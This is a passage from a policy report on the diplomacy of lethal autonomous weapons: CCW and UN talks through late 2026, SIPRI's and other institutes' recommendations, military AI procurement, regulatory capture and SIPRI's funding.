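By the CCW's review conference in December 2021, 40 countries had called for new law. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing negotiations. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, which won little support. The conference settled on ten days of talks in 2022 to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures. In 2023 the parties gave the GGE the more definite task of formulating elements of an instrument by 2026, but left open whether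 it would be binding.

Support grew during those three years. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 CCW parties that wanted to move towards negotiations. A year later, 76 states supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were among the CCW's 128 parties. That is about 55% of the parties, enough to win a majority vote but not to start negotiations under a consensus rule.

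In the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution, the votes were lopsided:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | What the resolution did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Set up consultations in New York |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Urged the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| October 2026, in the Assembly's First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Called for negotiations on rules |

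The figures for 2024 come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), and the quotation is from the UN General Assembly's resolution of December 2025. Support stayed almost level while the request became more demanding, which is more impressive than a rising vote for the same text. But the resolutions are not binding, so it is easier for a state to vote for one than to accept limits on its own weapons.

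The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against the October 2026 resolution, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. China abstained. In Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls China's position calculated ambiguity, because Beijing favours a binding instrument only once conditions are ripe.

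### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties had very different proposals to consider when they met in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to begin negotiating rules. In early October the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior, while the ICRC and campaign groups wanted the work done in one year.

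When the conference ended early on 21 November, the parties had agreed that a group of governmental experts would spend two years developing an instrument and would recommend its legal form. Anews reports that the group may recommend a binding protocol. The timetable is closer to the ICRC's than to that of the United States, but the United States and Russia avoided committing to a treaty.

Both countries opposed binding rules, though according to accounts of the week, Russia did more to obstruct the talks. The News reported that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia was fighting over procedure to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference. If that was its motive, some of the delay had little to do with autonomous weapons.

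Negotiators also spent hours on a few words. Some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", so the parties chose a milder verb, reported as "develop" in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* and as "elaborate" in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted a binding treaty. The change since 2021 is in what the parties have agreed to elaborate, which was "possible measures" then and is an instrument now.

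Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair. The parties now have a text to build on and a deadline, but any one of them can still block a treaty in 2028, as it could in 2026. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, expects the group to clarify which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. That keeps the two-tier structure and the old dispute over whether the first tier may go beyond existing law.

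### Treaties made outside the consensus rule

States that want stricter rules do not have to wait for every party to the CCW to agree. Governments have negotiated bans on mines and cluster munitions outside the convention, where no single state could veto the text. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened the convention's protocol on mines without banning them. Canada then invited willing governments to draft a ban among themselves, and 14 months later, in December 1997, they signed it in Ottawa. Norway began a similar process in 2007, after the CCW parties had failed to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions, and governments adopted a treaty banning those weapons in May 2008.

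The General Assembly offers another route because it can adopt a treaty by vote, without consensus. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and the Assembly adopted it by vote within days. Bruun and colleagues add that every state has a mission in New York, while some have none in Geneva. In 2025, however, most states still preferred the CCW for the time being, and Russia argues that discussing LAWS elsewhere would be counterproductive.

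The usual objection to negotiating a treaty outside the CCW is that, without the main military powers, it would not restrain the armies most likely to use these weapons. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munition treaty. Members may also leave a treaty when they feel threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were withdrawing from the mine treaty because of the danger from Russia.

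But the consensus rule does not guarantee that the military powers would be bound either. A CCW protocol applies only to states that choose to accept it, so Russia could allow a protocol to be adopted and never join it. Consensus does ensure that the military powers take part in the drafting, which makes them more likely to join but also makes the text more likely to require little of them.

The two routes can produce rules that coexist. The United States, Russia, China and India accept the CCW's restrictions on mines, while most other states have accepted the full ban. In 2011, the United States and others sought a CCW protocol on cluster munitions that was weaker than the existing ban. Many governments that had already banned the weapons refused to endorse it, and the attempt failed. States that drafted their own treaty on autonomous weapons now might later face the same choice between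 a weak protocol that binds some of the major powers and no protocol at all.

Autonomous weapons are also a harder subject for a treaty than mines were. Campaigners could show the public thousands of people maimed by mines, but few people can yet be shown to have died because a machine selected them. An inspector can recognise a mine by looking at it, whereas the difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software setting. Armies may also expect far more from autonomy than they did from mines. A group of willing states could still adopt the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, which would bind their own forces whatever Russia and the United States did. They would find it much harder to give up autonomous attacks on tanks and radars while their rivals kept the option.

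## What SIPRI and other institutes recommend, and where they differ

Campaign groups recommend a particular treaty to governments that have to choose between a weak agreement with the main military powers and a strict one without them. SIPRI and several other institutes mostly try to help these governments work out what they want, which is useful to diplomats but makes the institutes' own views harder to identify.

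### What counts as SIPRI's position

The Swedish state founded SIPRI in 1966, following a decision by parliament, and the institute now has about 100 people. SIPRI describes its mission as research, policy advice, dialogue and reliable public information. It does not campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons. Its publications, including Goussac and Boulanin's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), carry a notice that its Governing Board is not responsible for the views in them.

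A recommendation "by SIPRI" normally comes from the researchers named on the report's cover, not from the institute itself. Opinion pieces and interviews, such as Vincent Boulanin's remark to a Turkish newspaper that algorithms do not decide, commit the institute even less. But the same few people, mainly Boulanin, Laura Bruun, Netta Goussac and Alexander Blanchard, wrote most of SIPRI's reports on autonomous weapons, so their advice has been fairly consistent.

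### What has stayed the same and what has changed

SIPRI published a book on artificial intelligence and weapons in 1987. Its current work on autonomy began with a study of legal reviews of weapons (November 2015) and a study of the Geneva debate (March 2016).

SIPRI's researchers have repeatedly argued that human control requires limits on the weapon, the setting in which it is used and its user's role, and that governments should clarify what existing law already requires. From the 2020 report to Bruun's 2024 study of two-tier regulation, they have also urged governments to specify what people must do as well as what machines may do.

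SIPRI's researchers now treat decision-support systems as part of the same problem as autonomous weapons, because both change the role of people in decisions to use force. They have begun to study the officials who buy military AI and the companies that sell it, as well as the commanders who use it.

The 2020 report advised against putting detailed technical criteria into rules, but in 2026 Goussac and Boulanin asked governments to tell suppliers which error rates and confidence thresholds they will accept. The two positions are compatible, since a ministry can revise its requirements for suppliers much more easily than states can amend a treaty. Publishing such thresholds would also partly answer the complaint that SIPRI never specifies how much control is enough.

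SIPRI's researchers have not taken sides on whether the world needs a new treaty, leaving the question open in 2020 and again in 2025.

### The report of September 2025

For SIPRI's report of September 2025, Blanchard and Goussac held confidential interviews with government representatives from every UN regional group and with people from outside government. They wanted to know how governments choose between the possible next steps, and reached three findings:

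1. Governments weigh many considerations in private, but in public the debate looks like a simple choice between negotiating a binding treaty and not negotiating one.
2. They agree on more than it seems, and progress is slow because political will and leadership are lacking.
3. They may be missing a chance to align the talks on autonomous weapons with those on military AI in general.

The private considerations include how strict a rule would be, whether it would change what armies do, and which countries would support it. Domestic politics also matters. Several interviewees said that a country is more likely to stress humanitarian concerns if its foreign ministry takes the lead, and military usefulness if its defence ministry does.

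Interviewees disagreed about timing. Some thought the Geneva talks would produce new rules only after a notorious incident, just as Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 helped bring about the treaty banning them. Others worried that early rules might miss the most common uses of the weapons. Some expected a binding treaty to take another decade.

Blanchard and Goussac made three recommendations:

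1. Each government should consider the full range of options and be as open as possible about its views on them.
2. Any state that wants an instrument, binding or not, should build on the Geneva group's draft, whichever forum it prefers.
3. Governments should take account of the risks that autonomous weapons share with other uses of AI in decisions to use force.

Blanchard and Goussac describe options that include a political declaration, a manual on how the law of armed conflict applies, and a standing panel of experts that follows the technology. They expressly decline to advocate a single solution, arguing that no process or document could address every concern and that states should therefore pursue several at once.

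The second finding may be too optimistic. Most governments accept the CCW as a suitable forum, but for different reasons, some of them tactical. According to the interviews, supporters of a treaty kept the talks there because a small group of mostly Western states would not discuss the weapons anywhere else. Governments also disagree about substance, such as whether human control is already a legal duty, and more leadership alone would not settle these disagreements.

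The call for openness could also weaken the negotiating position of governments that follow it. A government that wants a treaty but admits it would settle for a declaration may well end up with a declaration. The advice to build on the Geneva draft is easier to follow, because a state can use the text without revealing the least it would accept.

### Treaty or nothing

In January 2026 Blanchard turned the first finding into an opinion piece for Transformer, a publication about AI, in which he criticised a "ban or bust" mentality. His argument runs roughly as follows:

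1. Governments debate autonomous weapons as if a binding treaty were the only result that would count as success.
2. In private, many of them are considering other results, such as political commitments or guidance on existing law.
3. These can influence how states behave and prepare the way for binding rules later.
4. Governments should therefore discuss the other options openly instead of treating anything less than a treaty as failure.

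Blanchard concedes that a franker debate might not bring governments closer together. It could reveal more agreement than they expected, or so many different considerations that a common position becomes harder to find.

Campaigners think offering lesser options mainly helps states that want delay. On 12 November, four days before the Review Conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots issued a joint statement that took the opposite view to Blanchard's, though it was not a reply. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch (2026) called a treaty negotiation with a deadline "the only credible way" to respond to the danger. The three organisations warned that without a mandate to negotiate, the talks would keep stalling while armies developed and deployed the weapons.

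Some of the people SIPRI interviewed similarly feared that unambitious states would cite any result, however weak, as proof that they had done their part. One rejected in advance a ban on "non-existent" weapons, which would not require any army to give anything up. Several people also warned that governments sometimes treat a political declaration as the final step.

Whether a modest agreement helps depends on what follows it. In Geneva, small steps have led to further steps, but slowly. Seven years passed between the 2019 principles and an agreed description of the weapons. A ban on mines followed soon after the modest agreement of 1996, but only because dissatisfied governments left the forum that had produced that agreement. Blanchard's third premise is therefore plausible but far from certain.

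The Review Conference reached an agreement short of a treaty. Blanchard could argue that the parties agreed because they left the legal form open, and campaigners could answer that opponents of a treaty wanted it left open. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview recorded soon afterwards, calls the outcome a setback for a binding treaty. The two-year deadline is probably the best protection against endless delay, because the experts must then recommend a legal form.

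### How other organisations answer

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic have advocated for a treaty since 2012, and their detailed legal research supports that goal.

UNIDIR, by contrast, is a United Nations institute that works for governments on every side, often as a host or note-taker. Much of UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), for example, summarises what participants said at five regional consultations on military AI, with some observations by UNIDIR. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands organised the consultations with France, Kenya and Pakistan. Views in such a document may be the participants' rather than UNIDIR's.

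The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND are American think tanks whose work on autonomy is mostly about its consequences for armed forces. CNAS published Horowitz and Scharre's account of meaningful human control. RAND's wargames on escalation provide evidence of what might go wrong but not answers to the legal questions in the table below, so RAND has no row.

The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) was set up to advise governments on military AI as a whole. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) describes it as an initiative of the Dutch foreign ministry, with The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies as its secretariat. Hiebert reports that the commission wants people to remain responsible from a system's design to its use, and wants AI never to be able to authorise a nuclear strike. It also recommends a permanent international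 dialogue and a network of specialists to share knowledge.

| | Is new law needed? | Should it bind states? | Should states ban weapons that target people? | What must a person do? | Which forum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI | Leaves this open | Leaves this open | Expects such weapons always to need supervision | Be reasonably certain of the effects and exercise judgement in each attack | Any, building on the Geneva draft |
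| UNIDIR | No position in its 2026 scenarios | — | No position in its 2026 scenarios | Exercise control that suits the weapon, target and setting | — |
| CNAS | — | — | — | Make an informed, conscious decision to use a properly tested weapon | — |
| GC REAIM | — | — | — | Remain responsible from design to use | A permanent dialogue on military AI |
| Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic (advocates) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of the wider ban they proposed in 2012 | Keep meaningful control | The CCW, within a year |

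An organisation may still have a view on a question marked with a dash. The entries also differ in authority, because those for CNAS come from one working paper by two authors, while those for Human Rights Watch give the organisation's own position.

Suppose a defence ministry is considering buying a munition that searches enemy trenches for soldiers. Human Rights Watch would tell it not to. SIPRI's researchers would ask whether a supervisor could stop the munition when someone surrenders, and whether the ministry had checked the manufacturer's claims. Horowitz and Scharre would ask whether the commander understood the munition well enough to make an informed decision. UNIDIR might walk the ministry's lawyers through its scenario of an assault on trenches in fog and let them draw their own conclusions. The commission would ask who was responsible at each stage, from the engineers to the troops.

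A cautious ministry could follow nearly all of this advice together, since a well-informed commander who properly supervises the weapon satisfies most of it. The exception is the advocates' call for a ban, which would make buying the munition unacceptable even with good supervision. The ICRC, which is not a campaign group in the usual sense, also wants to ban such weapons.

None of these organisations can force governments to follow its recommendations. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the statement from the 2024 summit on responsible military AI. In February 2026 the third summit drew on the commission's recommendations for its statement. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed it, according to Hiebert, and China, Israel, Russia and the United States did not.

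### Setting conditions when armies buy AI

Governments can act on SIPRI's recent work on procurement without waiting for a treaty. Armed forces buy much of their AI from companies, and a ministry can refuse to pay for a system that does not meet its conditions. Goussac and Boulanin describe a purchase in six phases, in which the military assesses its needs, specifies technical requirements, looks for suppliers, evaluates their offers and selects one, manages the contract and delivery, and reviews the result.

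Goussac and Boulanin consider two of these moments especially important. When officials write the requirements, they can turn a principle such as reliability into something testers can measure. When they sign the contract, they can settle what the supplier has to prove and who is responsible for which failures.

In the earlier example of a munition that attacked 30 of 100 actors pretending to surrender, a ministry could have set a maximum failure rate before any company built the weapon. It could also have required in the contract that the troops' instructions include every condition its lawyers set. The failure limit might have prevented the flaw, and the commander would have learned of it from the instructions.

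Armies do not want to wait as long for software as the US Air Force did for its F-35 fighter, which took about 15 years to get from the first concept to the first deliveries. So they are working more closely with suppliers, buying in repeated small steps, and trying new ways to check that systems are lawful and safe. Goussac and Boulanin think these reforms could make procurement more responsible if ministries decide at every step who is accountable. But they found it hard to establish how governments are applying their principles in the faster procedures.

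They recommend that states adapt procurement to their legal duties and commitments, publish what they expect of suppliers, and discuss the subject internationally. All three depend on officials who understand the technology. In a related essay, SIPRI points out that buying a finished product may be much quicker than commissioning a new one, but gives the military less control over how the company designs and tests it. A ministry without its own experts would have to rely on the seller's tests.

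*Collaboration without over-reliance* (Bruun and Goussac, 2026), published on an ICRC blog, applies this concern to the law. Bruun and Goussac agree that designers should consider the law of armed conflict from the start, but warn that states may come to rely too heavily on companies to make systems "lawful by design". A company can build a munition that recognises a no-strike list, but it cannot decide in advance whether destroying a particular radar will be worth the expected harm to civilians.

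UNIDIR's researchers put more emphasis on companies' conduct. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, argues that companies make important design choices long before anyone uses a system, so states need a shared framework for responsible behaviour by industry. The proposal is compatible with SIPRI's warning if governments write the framework, but it would be a poor remedy if the companies wrote it.

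### Companies and the rules that bind them

In SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture*, published on 26 November 2026, Blanchard and Bruun examine the possibility of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over the rules meant to restrain it. They accept that governments need companies' technical knowledge, since companies develop and maintain much of the technology. But they argue that states can keep the formal right to decide and still lose their independence if officials cannot tell technical advice from lobbying.

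The essay draws on a longer SIPRI report about the military AI industry, which Valori's *IA militare e lobbying* summarises. Companies hire former officials, use personal contacts, attend the meetings where rules are developed, and promote the idea that their products are necessary to win. They also fund research, go to court, and set conditions of use in their contracts. Some developers of general AI models speak openly about the dangers of their technology, but in a way that presents them as the only ones able to contain it.

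By this description, Anthropic's contract terms and its lawsuits against the US government count as attempts to shape the rules, whatever one thinks of the limits it was defending. So does a rival's decision to accept the government's terms, if it helps make "all lawful uses" a standard contract condition. A company can use the methods of influence on the list for good or bad ends. Blanchard and Bruun think elected governments should make the choice.

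Valori reports that SIPRI's researchers recommend three measures. States should define what role companies may play in policymaking, adopt national or international rules soon so that companies do not fill the gap, and train officials to question what companies tell them. High staff turnover makes this training difficult, because an official who has learned to spot a misleading accuracy figure may move to another post before the next contract.

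Governments are about to discuss military AI more regularly. On 30 October the General Assembly's First Committee adopted a resolution that provides for structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, and many states want industry to contribute to such talks.

### Who pays for the research

SIPRI depends heavily on government funding. Its operating income in 2025 was about 112.6 million Swedish kronor, according to SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* (2026). The Swedish parliament's core grant provided 28.4 million (25%), and outside funding for particular projects provided 78.9 million (70%). The Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Government to increase support to peace and security research* (2025) announced a further 14 million for that year. If the accounts include this money under projects, the Swedish state provided at least 38% of SIPRI's income.

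The Swedish government also appoints SIPRI's Governing Board. In its strategy for 2024–29, SIPRI (2024) says that it is not a government agency and that its independence depends partly on having several sources of income. It also acknowledges that some audiences may see it as less impartial now that Sweden has joined NATO. That perception could matter in talks that include Russia and China.

Project funding can influence which questions researchers study, even if nobody interferes with their findings. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the September 2025 report. The Dutch defence ministry and Canada's Department of National Defence, which both buy weapons, paid for the procurement report. SIPRI's donors in 2023 also included Taiwan's defence ministry, the American aid agency USAID and the UN's disarmament office.

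The Dutch government has an unusually large role in both the talks and the advice about them. A Dutch diplomat chaired the Geneva group, the Netherlands helped launch the summits on responsible military AI, and its foreign ministry created the commission that advises the summits. Blanchard and Goussac's advice to build on the Geneva draft and connect the two sets of talks fits Dutch policy. That does not make the advice wrong, and they give reasons that readers can assess. But SIPRI and the commission share a funder, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were funded separately.

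The procurement report recommends that defence ministries publish their standards, test suppliers' claims and keep clear records of who decided what. This is some evidence of independence, because the recommendations would give the report's funders more work and little justification for buying faster.

SIPRI's relations with companies will need similar care. Palantir and OpenAI sent representatives to its workshop on bias in military AI in February 2025, alongside governments and the ICRC. In September 2026 SIPRI held a closed two-day meeting of officials, academics and companies on how to develop lawful military AI (SIPRI 2026). A company can attend a workshop without funding it, and researchers can hardly study an industry if they don't talk to the companies in it. Closed meetings let people speak freely, but they prevent outsiders from seeing who influenced the conclusions.

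The researchers' advice on capture also affects their own institute. They want governments to consult bodies without commercial interests, including research institutes, and this would give SIPRI more influence. They also list funding for research bodies as one way companies shape public debate. SIPRI's own strategy names the private sector as a possible source of new money. If SIPRI accepted money from a company that sells military AI, readers would have good reason to ask whether it had influenced SIPRI's reports.
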